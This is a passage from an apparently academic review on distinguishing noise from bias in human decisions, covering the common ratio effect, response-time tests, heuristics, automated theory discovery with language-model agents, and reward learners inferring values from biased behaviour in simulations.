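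They also show that valuations can mislead. Suppose utility is the square root of money and a person's true valuation is $16, with a utility of 4. If noise raises or lowers that utility by 1, the stated valuation is $25 or $9, and the average is $17. Halving both probabilities doubles the effect of the noise, so the valuation becomes $36 or $4, and the average is $20. The averages differ by $3 although the preference is the same. McGranaghan and colleagues had noted this problem. In the standard case it creates a false common ratio effect, so it can't explain why they failed to find one. Other kinds of noise might explain it, because Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that under some of the assumptions in the original argument, almost any pattern of valuations is compatible with expected utility theory. Shubatt and Yang raise the related concern that complicated gambles cause systematic errors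 in people's valuations.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend a stricter test on choices that counts a common ratio effect only when the majority choice changes. In the example above, noise lowered the safe share from 88% to 62% but could not take it below 50%. Under this test, 41% of the 143 designs show the effect and 7% show the reverse. When they applied the test to the choices McGranaghan and colleagues had collected, the effect and its reverse each appeared 10% of the time.

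When data are pooled across many people, noise can make even the majority switch from the safer option in one pair to the riskier option in another, without anyone's preference changing. McGranaghan and colleagues describe a population in which half prefer the safer option in both pairs and half prefer the riskier one. When one option is certain, those who prefer safety always choose it and the others guess, so the population takes the safer option 75% of the time. When both chances are small, those who prefer safety guess and the others always choose the riskier option, so the population takes the safer option 25% of the time. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a test which allows for noise this arbitrary would seldom detect a real effect. That is a fair point about statistical power, but it doesn't rule out this strange population.

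Both sides agree that the choice of probabilities and prizes matters a great deal. Farres, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Subproportionality and Risk-Tolerance/Risk-Aversion Properties*, plan to collect valuations for 189 combinations of probabilities because earlier studies concentrated on only a few. In newer data, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, report regularities that no leading theory, including prospect theory, can explain.

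### What response times add

Asking one person the same question many times removes the problem of mixed populations, but it doesn't reveal what the person prefers unless we know something about the noise. Suppose someone faces the same two options ten times. A seems better by 1 point on seven occasions, and B seems better by 3 points on the other three. They choose A 70% of the time, but B is ahead by 0.2 points on average. An observer who saw only the choices would wrongly conclude that the person prefers A.

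Response times can expose this. Psychologists have documented for more than a century that people generally decide faster when the difference between the options is large, so this person would pick A slowly and B quickly. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, prove that response times can reveal a preference without any assumption about the shape of the noise. To apply their test, an experimenter times every repetition from zero and counts how many times the person has chosen each option by each moment. If A is never behind and is ahead at some point, the person prefers A.

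For example, suppose someone chooses A seven times out of eleven. If the fastest few choices are all A, and B's count never overtakes A's as slower choices are added, the data reveal a preference for A. If the two fastest choices are both B, the condition fails and the data don't reveal a preference either way. The method leaves such cases unclassified, so it gives a minimum for how many people have a particular preference.

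Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences* to reply to McGranaghan and colleagues. In their experiment, 115 students in Zurich each made 198 choices, 11 for each of 18 pairs of gambles. The condition revealed a preference in almost 90% of cases. Quite often the same student had a revealed preference for the certain amount in one pair and for the riskier gamble in its scaled-down version. No expected utility model can reproduce that pattern, whatever the shape of its noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that earlier choice data had not ruled out noise as the explanation, but they argue that their data do.

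This is the strongest evidence so far that the common ratio effect is more than random error, at least for these gambles and students. It assumes that the noise averages zero and that a fast choice indicates a large difference in value. The second assumption is doubtful when people act on impulse or from habit. For example, someone who grabs a biscuit without thinking would appear to strongly prefer biscuits.

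The phrase "true preferences" in the title also means less than it seems to, because the method only separates random error from whatever is stable in a person's choices. It would count a stable misreading of probabilities as a true preference, just as it would a considered wish, and distinguishing the two requires a different kind of task.

### Tasks with a known right answer

In the bingo-cage experiments that Mu and colleagues reanalysed, participants guessed which cage the balls came from. Bayes' rule gives the best guess, so a researcher can see the direction of their mistakes.

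Suppose two-thirds of the balls in cage A are red, half of those in cage B are red, and a die selects A one time in three. A person sees six balls drawn from the selected cage and guesses which cage it was. A sample of four red balls and two blue matches the proportions in cage A exactly, but the probability of A is only 41%, because the die was more likely to select B. With five red balls and one blue, it rises to 58%. The best guess is B for the four-red sample and A for the five-red one. A person who gives the sample too much weight says A both times, and one who gives the die's odds too much weight says B both times. A person whose errors are only random makes both kinds of mistake, mostly when the probability is close to 50%.

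Mistakes near 50% also do little to lower a person's chance of picking the correct cage. Mu and colleagues therefore measured efficiency, which is that chance divided by the chance under Bayes' rule. Average efficiency was above 96% in both main sets of experiments, even though a significant share of participants had one of the two biases. Participants received no feedback between questions, so they had little opportunity to learn to correct a bias while the researchers were measuring it.

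A similar test works for gambles if the experimenter removes the risk and keeps the arithmetic. For example, a participant could be offered the average contents of 100 boxes, ten containing $25 each and the rest empty. The payment is always $2.50. Calculating the expected value of a 10% chance of $25 takes the same multiplication, but the gamble adds the risk of getting nothing. Someone who pays $4 for the gamble may enjoy taking a chance, but paying that much for the boxes is a mistake because their payment is certain.

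In economic experiments of this kind, people have misjudged riskless versions of lotteries in much the way prospect theory describes for lotteries, and those who did were also much more likely to misjudge the lotteries themselves. This suggests that many choices that seem to reflect attitudes to risk come from the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth.

That reading depends on participants understanding the boxes. A person who believes that the experimenter will open one box at random is valuing a lottery, so their answers will match their lottery answers simply because they misunderstood the task. Researchers can separately analyse the people who pass a comprehension test, but those people are probably also better at the arithmetic, so their results may understate how often difficulty causes errors. Careless answers could also produce matching patterns in the two tasks, because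 the scales match. On a scale from $0 to $25, a random slip can land much further above $2.50 than below it, just as slips on the early-switching list could add more safe choices than they could remove.

### When noise turns into bias

So far noise and bias have been rival explanations. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* proposes that noise produces bias, because the brain stores a probability as an imprecise signal and then combines the signal with expectations about which probabilities are common.

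A simplified version shows how this creates a bias. Suppose a person's impressions of a stated chance vary around the true figure with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. In their experience, chances are centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of 30 points. The most accurate estimate gives 90% of the weight to the impression and 10% to experience. A person who estimates this way treats a 10% chance as 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14% on average, and a 90% chance as 86%. Repeating the question averages out the variation in the impressions but leaves the pull towards 50%. If the standard deviation of the impressions doubles to 20 points, the person relies more on experience and treats the 10% chance as about 22% on average.

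This version predicts the largest distortions at the ends of the scale, but people barely distort 0% and 100%. The full account therefore uses a mental scale that is most precise near both ends. Near 10%, the same internal noise covers a wider range of probabilities towards the middle than towards zero, so the average estimate is still too high, while estimates at the ends stay accurate.

In one task, which had a known right answer and involved no gambling, 86 people judged what percentage of the dots in a picture had a certain colour. Models with uneven precision fitted their errors better than models with equal precision everywhere. The researchers found the same pattern of precision in data on how people price lotteries and choose between them. In a new dot experiment, they made two ranges of percentages especially common. The expectations they inferred from participants' answers shifted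 to match those ranges, while the pattern of precision stayed the same.

Noise and bias are hard to separate here. The pull towards 50% is predictable, so it counts as a bias, but it exists only because the signal is noisy, and it makes the person more accurate. In the simplified example, someone who ignored experience would be right on average, but their mean squared error would be 100 instead of 90. The pull is a mistake if we compare the person with a perfect reader of probabilities, but not if we compare them with the best that an imprecise reader can do.

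It also means that the bias should grow when people are tired or rushed, if that makes their impressions less precise, and shift when they have recently seen a different range of probabilities. *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) attributes changes in people's attitudes to risk at different stakes to a similar imprecision. An error model that holds the bias fixed while the noise varies would miss the connection between the two.

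## Experiments that detect rules of thumb and limited planning

Suppose someone chooses between two flats by comparing the rents, and looks at nothing else unless the rents are equal. A reward learner that assumes the person weighed every feature would infer that they don't care about space or noise, even if they care a great deal about both and never checked. Avoiding that mistake requires questions on which a rule of thumb and a full comparison lead to different choices.

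### Three rules and one choice

Psychologists often study such rules by asking people which of two products is better, given yes-or-no verdicts from several experts. Each expert has a stated validity, which is the probability that the expert's rating points to the better product. Three rules come up repeatedly:

- **Take-the-best** goes through the experts from most to least accurate, stops at the first one who rates the products differently, and picks the product that expert prefers.
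- **Tallying** counts the yes votes for each product and picks the one with more.
- **Weighted adding** adds up the validities of the experts who voted yes and picks the product with the larger total.

In one example, four experts have validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The first recommends only product A, the second and third recommend only product B, and the fourth rejects both. Take-the-best stops at the first expert and picks A. Tallying picks B by two votes to one, and weighted adding picks B by 1.5 to 0.9. Separating tallying from weighted adding requires a second question.

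| Votes for A | Votes for B | Take-the-best | Tallying | Weighted adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Experts 2 and 3 | A | B | B (1.5 to 0.9) |
| Experts 1 and 2 | Experts 3 and 4 | A | Guess | A (1.7 to 1.3) |

Most pairs of products are much less useful. Four experts can rate a product in 16 ways, which makes 120 different pairs. All three rules pick the same product in 84 of them, or 70%. In another 27 the votes are tied, so tallying picks at random, while take-the-best and weighted adding agree in all but one. Take-the-best picks a different product from the other two rules in only nine pairs (7.5%). The rules agree so often because they use the same votes, and the product that the most accurate expert favors usually gets more votes overall.

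This overlap has misled researchers. The priority heuristic, a rule of thumb for choosing between gambles, looked impressive in its first tests, but in 89% of the choices it made the same prediction as a version of cumulative prospect theory. It did far worse once other researchers added questions where the two made different predictions. Some rules overlap much less. In the simulations in *A Minimal Model of Bounded Trade-Off Screening in Multi-Attribute Choice* (2026), a rule that can reject an option for one poor feature chose differently from weighted adding on 86.5% of random pairs.

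Even "weighted adding" can refer to more than one error model. Some researchers first subtract 0.5 from each validity, because an expert who is right half the time does no better than chance. The weights are then 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the first expert outweighs the third and fourth together. With the original weights, the third and fourth together outweigh the first.

### AutoCog

An adaptive experiment can find the few useful questions, but only for the rules on its list. Two systems published in June 2026 use AI agents to extend the list as the answers come in. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, built AutoCog for product choices like those above. It starts with two theories, each written as a short program that gives the probability of choosing each product, and repeats four steps:

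1. For each theory, a language model designs an experiment that should favour it over its rival. Simulations check that 25 participants would be enough to tell the two apart.
2. The software recruits 25 people online for each experiment.
3. It simulates both theories on the same questions and compares the results with people's choices.
4. The language model revises or replaces the theory that did worse.

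Jagadish and colleagues measured error as the average squared gap between the predicted and actual share of choices for product B. The errors given here are the square roots of those averages, which show the typical gap in percentage points.

The first test of AutoCog used simulated people who followed one of the three rules, and AutoCog started from the other two. After five cycles without noise, the better of its two final theories was typically within 5 points of the true rule, while the starting theories were 26 points away. The average gap for both final theories was 11 points. It was still about 10 when coin flips replaced half of the simulated choices, and rose to 17 when they replaced three-quarters. AutoCog was less successful at recovering how the rules worked. A second language model rated the similarity between the recovered and true mechanisms from 0 to 1, and its average rating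 fell from 0.70 without noise to 0.53 with the most noise.

The language model had probably read about all three rules in training, so Jagadish and colleagues also simulated people who behaved oddly, for example by always repeating their last answer. AutoCog reproduced four of six odd strategies within five cycles. The other two, relying on a single expert and going against the majority, took up to 20. AutoCog found the habit of repeating answers in all three attempts with designed questions, but in none of three with random questions. Random questions often did better than designed ones in the simulations by Musslick and by Dubova described earlier. Three attempts are too few to be conclusive, but random questions may seldom expose a strategy that nobody has listed.

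The first run with people used yes-or-no ratings. It started from take-the-best and weighted adding, and took five cycles and 250 participants. In the winning theory, people raise each expert's validity to a power and then add up the results, with an exponent that varies from person to person. An exponent of 0 makes all the weights equal, which is tallying, and an exponent of 1 gives ordinary weighted adding. With an exponent of 5, the weights in the example become 0.59, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.08. Each expert then outweighs all the less accurate ones combined, so the theory favours the same product as take-the-best in all 120 pairs.

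The typical gap between the best theory and people's choices fell from 30 points after the first cycle to 10 after the fifth. On an older study with 24 product pairs, which AutoCog had not used, the new theory's gap was 19 points, modestly better than the 23 for weighted adding and well below the 28 for each of the other two rules. Two earlier projects involving some of the same researchers had arrived at an equivalent model by other methods.

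**Ratings on a scale.** The second run used numerical ratings, such as 4 out of 5, with another 250 people. AutoCog discarded both starting rules, take-the-best and tallying, within two cycles. It ended with a theory in which each extra point on an expert's scale counts for less than the one before. Jagadish and colleagues preregistered the theory's predictions and tested them on 150 new participants. When the theory and an older rule predicted different choices, people chose as the theory predicted 63% to 68% of the time, depending on the rule. In 58% of choices, they also preferred a product rated 1 by one expert and 4 by another to a product the same experts rated 0 and 5. A third prediction, that the same differences would matter less higher up the scale, received only weak support, with an effect of 3 percentage points and a 95% interval that included zero.

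The follow-up left out AutoCog's other final theory, in which people treat each rating as either good enough or not, though it had fitted the 250 people equally well. Jagadish and colleagues preferred the theory they tested because the other predicted a near-even split on more than half of the questions. But someone who counts any rating above zero as good enough would also prefer the 1 over 0 to the 5 over 4, so the 58% doesn't distinguish the two theories.

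In a September follow-up, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) ran 25 cycles in which Centaur, a language model trained on people's answers in 160 psychology experiments, made the choices instead of human participants. The better of the two resulting theories came within 14 points of the human choices from the second run, compared with 33 for take-the-best and 40 for tallying. The theories AutoCog had found with people came within 13, but it had developed them on those same data. A simulator may be good enough for this purpose if it reproduces the differences on which the theories disagree. Otherwise, the loop will produce a theory of Centaur rather than of people, and only new human data can reveal the mistake.

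### Which coin flips look random?

The second system, auto-psych, chooses its questions by expected information gain. In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) used it to study how people judge randomness. A fair coin is equally likely to produce HTHTHTHT and HTTHHHTH, but most people think the second looks more random. Participants saw two sequences and picked the one that looked more random.

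The system started with four theories from the literature. In each round, one agent proposed 100 to 300 pairs of sequences, and the software kept the 32 or so expected to give the most information about which theory was right. Once the answers were in, a critic agent looked for patterns that the best theory failed to reproduce, and another agent wrote new theories to account for them.

In simulations, Prystawski and colleagues removed one of the four theories from the list and generated answers from it. They also generated answers from four "alien" rules that no psychologist would propose, such as judging a sequence more random the more heads it has. The best theory auto-psych found was consistently closer to the theory or rule behind the answers than the best theory it had started with. Even with good questions, recovery was much less reliable without the critic and the revisions it prompted.

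They then ran the whole process three times with people. Each run had three rounds of 40 participants, for a total of 360 if nobody took part twice. They checked each winning theory by refitting it to the data from the other two runs.

| Run that produced the theory | Variation explained in the other runs | Best starting theory on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 50% |
| Second | 66% | 58% |
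| Third | 64% | 62% |

The third run's advantage is too small to be sure of. Prystawski and colleagues refitted the parameters, so the table tests the form of each theory, not its previously learned parameter values.

The winning theories explain the judgements differently. In those from the first two runs, people compare a sequence with a mental picture of what random flips look like, including how often heads and tails alternate. In the theory from the third run, people weigh the evidence that a fair coin produced the sequence, and become suspicious if heads and tails are too evenly balanced. Yet the predictions of any two winning theories typically differed by no more than about 9 percentage points. A reward learner could therefore use any of them to predict these judgements, but it would need the correct explanation to decide which judgements are mistakes.

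### Watching what people look at

Someone who stops at the first expert can make the same choices as someone who reads every rating but gives the first expert an enormous weight. Experimenters can tell them apart by covering the ratings and recording which ones each person uncovers. In the four-expert example, a person using take-the-best would uncover the first expert's two ratings and stop if they differed, while a person adding up all the ratings would uncover all eight.

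This is called process tracing. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (2021) describes an early computerised version, Mouselab, in which participants clicked to uncover prizes and probabilities in a table before choosing a gamble. Payne and colleagues used it in the 1980s to show that people adapt their strategies to the task.

Clicks show what a person looked at, which isn't always what they used to decide. Someone may uncover all eight ratings and then just follow the first expert. Covering the information may also change people's strategies, because clicking takes effort. In an experiment that left every rating in view, some form of weighted adding best described 87% of the 79 participants. A reward learner trained on data from experiments with covered ratings might therefore overestimate how often people take shortcuts in other settings.

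Choosing a gamble in Mouselab doesn't affect what comes next, so the task can't measure planning. A later version, Mouselab-MDP, asks people to guide a spider through a branching maze. As *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (2024) explains, each position hides a gain or a loss, which participants can click to reveal for a small fee before they choose a route. Their score is the sum of the values along the route minus the fees. A person who never clicks beyond the first step may miss a large prize at the end, and an observer who saw only the route might think they didn't want it.

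### Choosing the maze

How much the clicks reveal depends on the maze. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) calculated which maze would reveal most about a planner. All the behaviour in this study was simulated.

The mazes were trees in which every position led to two others, or to three in some extra tests. The two-branch trees were two to six levels deep. Each position was worth −4, −2, 2 or 4 points, and each click deducted 1 point. The simulated planners had a planning horizon of 1, 2 or 3, which was the number of steps they looked ahead when deciding whether another click was worth the deduction. They could remember either two or five revealed values. When a planner exceeded its memory limit, it treated the oldest value as if it had never seen it.

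Combining three planning horizons with two memory sizes gives six kinds of planner, and identifying one of them takes 2.6 bits of information. Dubey and colleagues simulated 120 sets of clicks for each of four trees and calculated how much an observer who knew the planning model would learn from the clicks about which kind of planner produced them.

| Depth of tree | Average information about the planner | Planner correctly identified |
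|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 0 bits | 17% |
| 3 levels | 1.4 bits | 65% |
| 4 levels | 1.9 bits | 80% |
| 5 levels | 2.0 bits | 88% |

All six planners behaved alike in the smallest tree, so an observer could only guess which one was acting. Deeper trees gave the planners more chances to behave differently.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that no single tree is best for every purpose. The best evidence for this is that the five-level tree gave the most total information for five of the six planners, but never the most per click. The three-level tree gave the most per click for four planners, and the four-level tree did for the other two. An experimenter with little time might prefer several short mazes to one long one.

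Some of their other evidence is weaker. They report that the smallest tree was perfect at recognising planners with a horizon of 1 and the smaller memory, but that tree provided no information about any planner. Guessing the same planner every time would be right for that one and wrong for the other five, which gives exactly the 17% in the table. In a smaller test, four levels also did better than five at identifying planners, by 100% to 83%, but the difference was one planner in six, and the larger test reversed it.

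In this comparison, an experimenter who picked the largest tree would have done as well as one who ran the full calculation. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of mazes they considered, and expect calculation to matter more when mazes differ in other ways. They also trained a neural network as a faster substitute for the calculation. It ranked the four trees correctly, but in the five-level tree it identified the planner only 46% of the time, compared with 88% for the full calculation. The network could therefore help to choose a maze, but it would be a poor way to interpret the clicks. The researchers chose one maze for everyone, and they leave for later an adaptive experiment that would choose each person's next maze based on their earlier clicks.

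### When people change or mix rules

A rule identified in one task may not carry over to another. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022) varied the fee for clicking and the size of the possible rewards in the spider maze, to show that people gradually adjust how much they plan according to what planning costs and earns. *The importance of learning when making inferences* (Rieskamp, 2008) re-examined two earlier experiments and argued that people learn from experience which strategy to use. An experiment that tells people whether they were right may therefore change the rule it is measuring. AutoCog avoided this by giving no feedback until the end, but outside the laboratory people often learn the results of their choices.

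Averaging over different settings can also hide the change between them. *A Minimal Model of Bounded Trade-Off Screening in Multi-Attribute Choice* simulated someone who tolerated poor features more in one setting than in another. A model with only one level of tolerance gave an estimate in between, which was wrong for both settings.

People may also mix rules within a single session. Suppose someone uses take-the-best half the time and weighted adding the other half. On the first question in the table of rules, they pick A 50% of the time, and a reward learner using the Boltzmann-rational model would conclude that they value the two products equally. Other questions can expose the mixture, because this person answers consistently whenever the two rules agree. AutoCog's first run with people included a mixture of this kind, but the mixture's predictions were typically off by 22 points, compared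 with 10 for the winning theory. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) models people who switch between paying attention and answering out of habit. Choices alone often don't provide enough information to measure this switching, so the model also uses response times.

### When a theory can fit anything

A theory with enough adjustable parts will fit almost any set of choices, so a good fit achieved by adding rules, mixtures and exponents is weak evidence for the theory. A theory can also fit better than its rivals and still fit poorly. Moshagen and Hilbig (2011), in *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification*, warn against simply picking the rule that matches the largest number of a person's choices. That method treats every mismatch as a random slip, even if the mismatches follow a pattern, and doesn't check whether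 the chosen rule fits well.

In later simulations, the simulated people used a rule that was missing from the list: they ignored the most accurate expert and tallied the rest. The analysis wrongly classified 93% of them as ordinary talliers. When the researchers added a catch-all model with a separate error rate for each type of question and a penalty for its flexibility, the analysis correctly left 99.9% of them unclassified. A catch-all model can therefore detect wrong theories that the random-choice safeguard would miss.

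The two automated systems discourage excess flexibility in other ways. AutoCog draws a theory's parameters from the whole range the theory allows instead of tuning them to the data, so a theory that permits almost any behaviour makes vague predictions and scores badly. Auto-psych takes a little off a theory's score for every line of code. AutoCog doesn't check that a theory's code matches its written description, so the code of a high-scoring theory may implement a different mechanism from the one described.

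AutoCog's winning theory would also make it hard for a reward learner to separate what people value from how they misweigh it. In the product experiments, participants were told how accurate each expert was, so a researcher could see when someone gave the first expert too much weight. A reward learner has no such reference, because it must infer how much rent, space, light and quiet should matter to a person choosing a flat. Suppose one person values the four features at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 but, when choosing, raises these weights to the fifth power, which gives the later features too little weight relative to the first. Another person values them at 0.59, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.08 and weighs them correctly. The two would give any flat the same total score, so they would make the same choices and the same slips at the same rates. Their clicks would also match if both looked at every feature before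 deciding, as they may.

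## Simulations in which reward learners face known biases

Researchers cannot observe what a person choosing a flat values, so they cannot directly check whether a reward learner has inferred it correctly. They can run this check on a simulated person. They specify a reward function and a bias, compute how someone with both would behave, and give the reward learner only that behaviour. They then compare the reward function it infers with the one they specified.

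In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain why volunteers would be a poor substitute. An experimenter can't choose a volunteer's biases. Asking volunteers what they value doesn't solve the problem, because their answers may be biased in ways the experimenter has also misjudged.

Many of these simulations use a gridworld, a map of squares on which the simulated person moves one square at a time and collects rewards in certain places. The early ones date from the 2010s, when many researchers expected AI systems to learn values mainly by watching people act. With RLHF, comparisons between answers have since become the usual source of feedback, but in studies from 2025 and 2026 researchers still hide a reward function or a bias and try to recover it.

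### A walk past the doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a reward learner that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting together. Each hypothesis specifies how much the person values each restaurant on a map, which ones they think are open, how steeply they discount, how noisy their choices are, and whether they foresee their own changes of mind. The learner computes the probability of the observed route under each hypothesis and updates by Bayes' rule.

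In one route, Alice sets out on the shortest path to a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. Another branch of the same shop was closer to her starting point, so she would have gone there if she had simply wanted a doughnut. If she had simply wanted the café, she would have kept walking.

Hyperbolic discounting can explain why Alice sets out for the café but stops for a doughnut. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to her and a meal at the café 13, and she divides each value by 1 plus the number of steps to get there. At the start, the café is 9 steps away and worth 13/10 = 1.3 to her, while the closer doughnut shop is 5 steps away and worth 6/6 = 1, so she heads for the café. Five steps later, she is one step from the other doughnut shop, which is now worth 6/2 = 3, and four steps from the café, which is worth 13/5 = 2.6, so she goes in for a doughnut.

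Evans and colleagues call a person like Alice naive, because she didn't foresee changing her mind. A sophisticated planner with the same tastes would foresee it and take a detour to the café. If the detour is 11 steps long, the café is still worth 13/12 = 1.08 at the start, slightly more than the closer doughnut.

If temptation explains Alice's route, she values the café at between 10 and 15. With these distances, she would have gone straight to the closer doughnut shop if she valued the café at less than 10, and would have walked past the other one if she valued the café at more than 15. But other explanations also fit the route, and each suggests a different follow-up.

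| Explanation | What Alice wants most | What we would expect next |
|---|---|---|
| She gave in to temptation | The café | She reaches the café if an equally short route avoids the doughnuts |
| She didn't know the closer branch was open | A doughnut | She goes to the closer branch once someone tells her |
| She prefers the farther branch | That branch's doughnuts | She still goes to the farther branch after someone tells her |
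| She was moving at random | Unclear | She often ends up somewhere else |

Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain Alice's route without telling them anything else about her. They largely agreed with the reward learner, and both ranked a false belief or a liking for the farther branch above temptation. Temptation ranked lower because it explains the route only if the café's value falls within a narrow range. In another experiment, people first saw two earlier trips to the café and learned that Alice knew which restaurants were open. They rated temptation highest. The extra information made the other explanations less plausible, which is also the purpose of a well-chosen question in an adaptive experiment.

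In the last experiment, a simulated person chose the doughnut shop on two trips and the café on one. A learner that ignored hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. The full version gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges thought so too. This is weak support because a sample of 50 is too small to distinguish 54% from an even split. Agreement with human judges also can't show that an inference is correct, because the judges may share the learner's assumptions about temptation. Evans and colleagues themselves wanted a better standard than human opinion.

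### Learning the bias from data

Evans and colleagues had to list the possible biases in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the bias from behaviour instead, because assuming the wrong one can do harm. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A learner that assumed hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

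Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning the bias with no assumptions at all. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because an account with every reward reversed would still fit all the tasks. They therefore add one of two further assumptions:

- **Known rewards.** The learner knows what the person wants in some tasks. It works out the bias from those tasks and uses it to infer the rewards in others.
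- **Near-optimal behaviour.** The learner assumes that the person plans fairly well. It starts with a model of a perfect planner and adjusts that model to fit the behaviour.

Both are normative assumptions, since each tells the learner something about which behaviour counts as success.

The error model is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs behaviour. In the known-reward version, Shah and colleagues trained it on 7,000 examples of behaviour with known rewards. They then froze the network and adjusted the rewards for 1,000 new examples until its output matched the behaviour. In the near-optimal version, they first trained the network on simulated perfect planners, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

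Shah and colleagues simulated people with one of five biases: naive hyperbolic discounting, sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, overconfidence that moves would go as intended, and the corresponding underconfidence. They also simulated unbiased people, and made a noisy version of each kind of person. To score a learner, they planned optimally for the rewards it had inferred and measured what share of the maximum possible true reward the plan earned. The first two columns of percentages are averages over the five biases, and the last also includes the unbiased people.

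| Error model | Biased, without noise | Biased and noisy | All simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 86% | 55% | 67% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann-rational planning | 75% | 84% | 80% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 87% | 93% | 90% |
| Network that starts near-optimal and adjusts | 87% | 85% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes perfect planning | 95% | 56% | 72% |

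On average, both ways of learning the bias did better than the networks with a fixed assumption. But Shah and colleagues were disappointed, because a neural network only approximates planning. When the simulated person was a perfect planner, the exact planner recovered 98% of the reward, while the learned ones recovered between 86% and 89%. The team concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias, and that for the foreseeable future researchers would need to combine data with what they already know about human biases.

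The table supports that verdict only for simulated people who make no random errors. The exact planner ignored their biases but still did best with them, probably because they tended to end up at the most valuable place on the map anyway. It did far worse than either learned model when the simulated people made random errors. Real people make such errors, so the results were more encouraging for learning the bias than the verdict suggests.

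In a further test without the near-optimal start, the learner recovered only 2.6% of the possible reward, yet it predicted behaviour better. On new maps, it predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the version with the near-optimal start. The network and the rewards together fitted the behaviour well, but nothing had forced the learner to separate values from errors correctly. As the theorem implies, accurate predictions are therefore poor evidence that a reward learner has found the right values.

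### What known rewards make possible

Later work has largely overcome the technical obstacle that Shah and colleagues met in the known-reward version. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) drops the model of planning and instead trains a network to predict rewards from behaviour, using examples in which the rewards are known. On the gridworld test that Shah and colleagues designed, the network came close to the maximum score for every kind of simulated person.

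Schwarzer and colleagues also tested the learner on a simulated robot arm. In one task, the arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrators only gestured towards the goal and never moved the object. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the gestures got no closer than the starting point. In a simpler reaching task, the learner also worked when demonstrators consistently reached for the wrong place, as long as the error was regular enough to reverse.

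The method needs a lot of training data. When Schwarzer and colleagues cut the number of training tasks from 1,280 to 80 and the labelled observations per task from 10,000 to 100, performance on the pick-and-place task with a harder set of flawed demonstrations fell from 78% to 2%. When the labelled observations did not cover situations that the robot later reached, the learner sometimes inferred rewards that the robot could exploit without doing the task.

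A larger difficulty is obtaining the known rewards. In a simulator the researcher writes them, but work with people requires tasks whose goal isn't in dispute, such as landing a spacecraft in a game. The method also assumes that people behave the same way during training and in later use. If they plan carefully in the game but follow a rule of thumb when choosing a flat, the learner will correct for the wrong errors.

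In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues assumed that the whole reward function is known and tried to infer only the bias. Their simulated drivers planned well but noticed only some of the objects on the road. A driver who overlooks ice will drive straight across it, which an observer might mistake for a preference for ice.

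Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies to notice or overlook ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The learner estimated each driver's tendencies from 125 short drives. Its estimates were good for ice and cones but worse for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that even drivers who tended to overlook parked cars usually paid attention to them, so this tendency seldom affected how they drove. Harmful biases may therefore be hard to measure in the situations where people have most reason to overcome them.

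Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether a standard learner could compensate for having the wrong error model. They gave it the true penalties and the reward for reaching the goal, and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, change the discount factor and increase the noise. In a scenario chosen to expose the problem, the original driver crossed either of two ice patches about equally often. The best-fitting standard model mostly crossed one of them, behaved more erratically, and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A researcher who checked the model's predictions in this scenario would have noticed the mismatch.

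In a more realistic test, the learner recovered the attention biases of 215 simulated drivers in road scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. It needed about 12 minutes of driving from each. Banerjee and colleagues leave the harder problem of inferring rewards and attention together to future work, and they have not yet tested the method on human drivers.

### Why biased behaviour can reveal more

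Chan and colleagues found that people with certain biases are often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational person. In their driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and the learner had to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake. The learner could therefore infer more from the short-sighted drivers' behaviour, because it depended more on what they valued.

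Chan and colleagues report their results as log loss, which can be converted into the typical probability the learner gave the true reward function. That probability was 50% after the learner watched the driver who planned three steps ahead and 44% for the driver who planned five. For the driver who planned seven steps ahead, it was about 25%, which is about what the learner would give by guessing.

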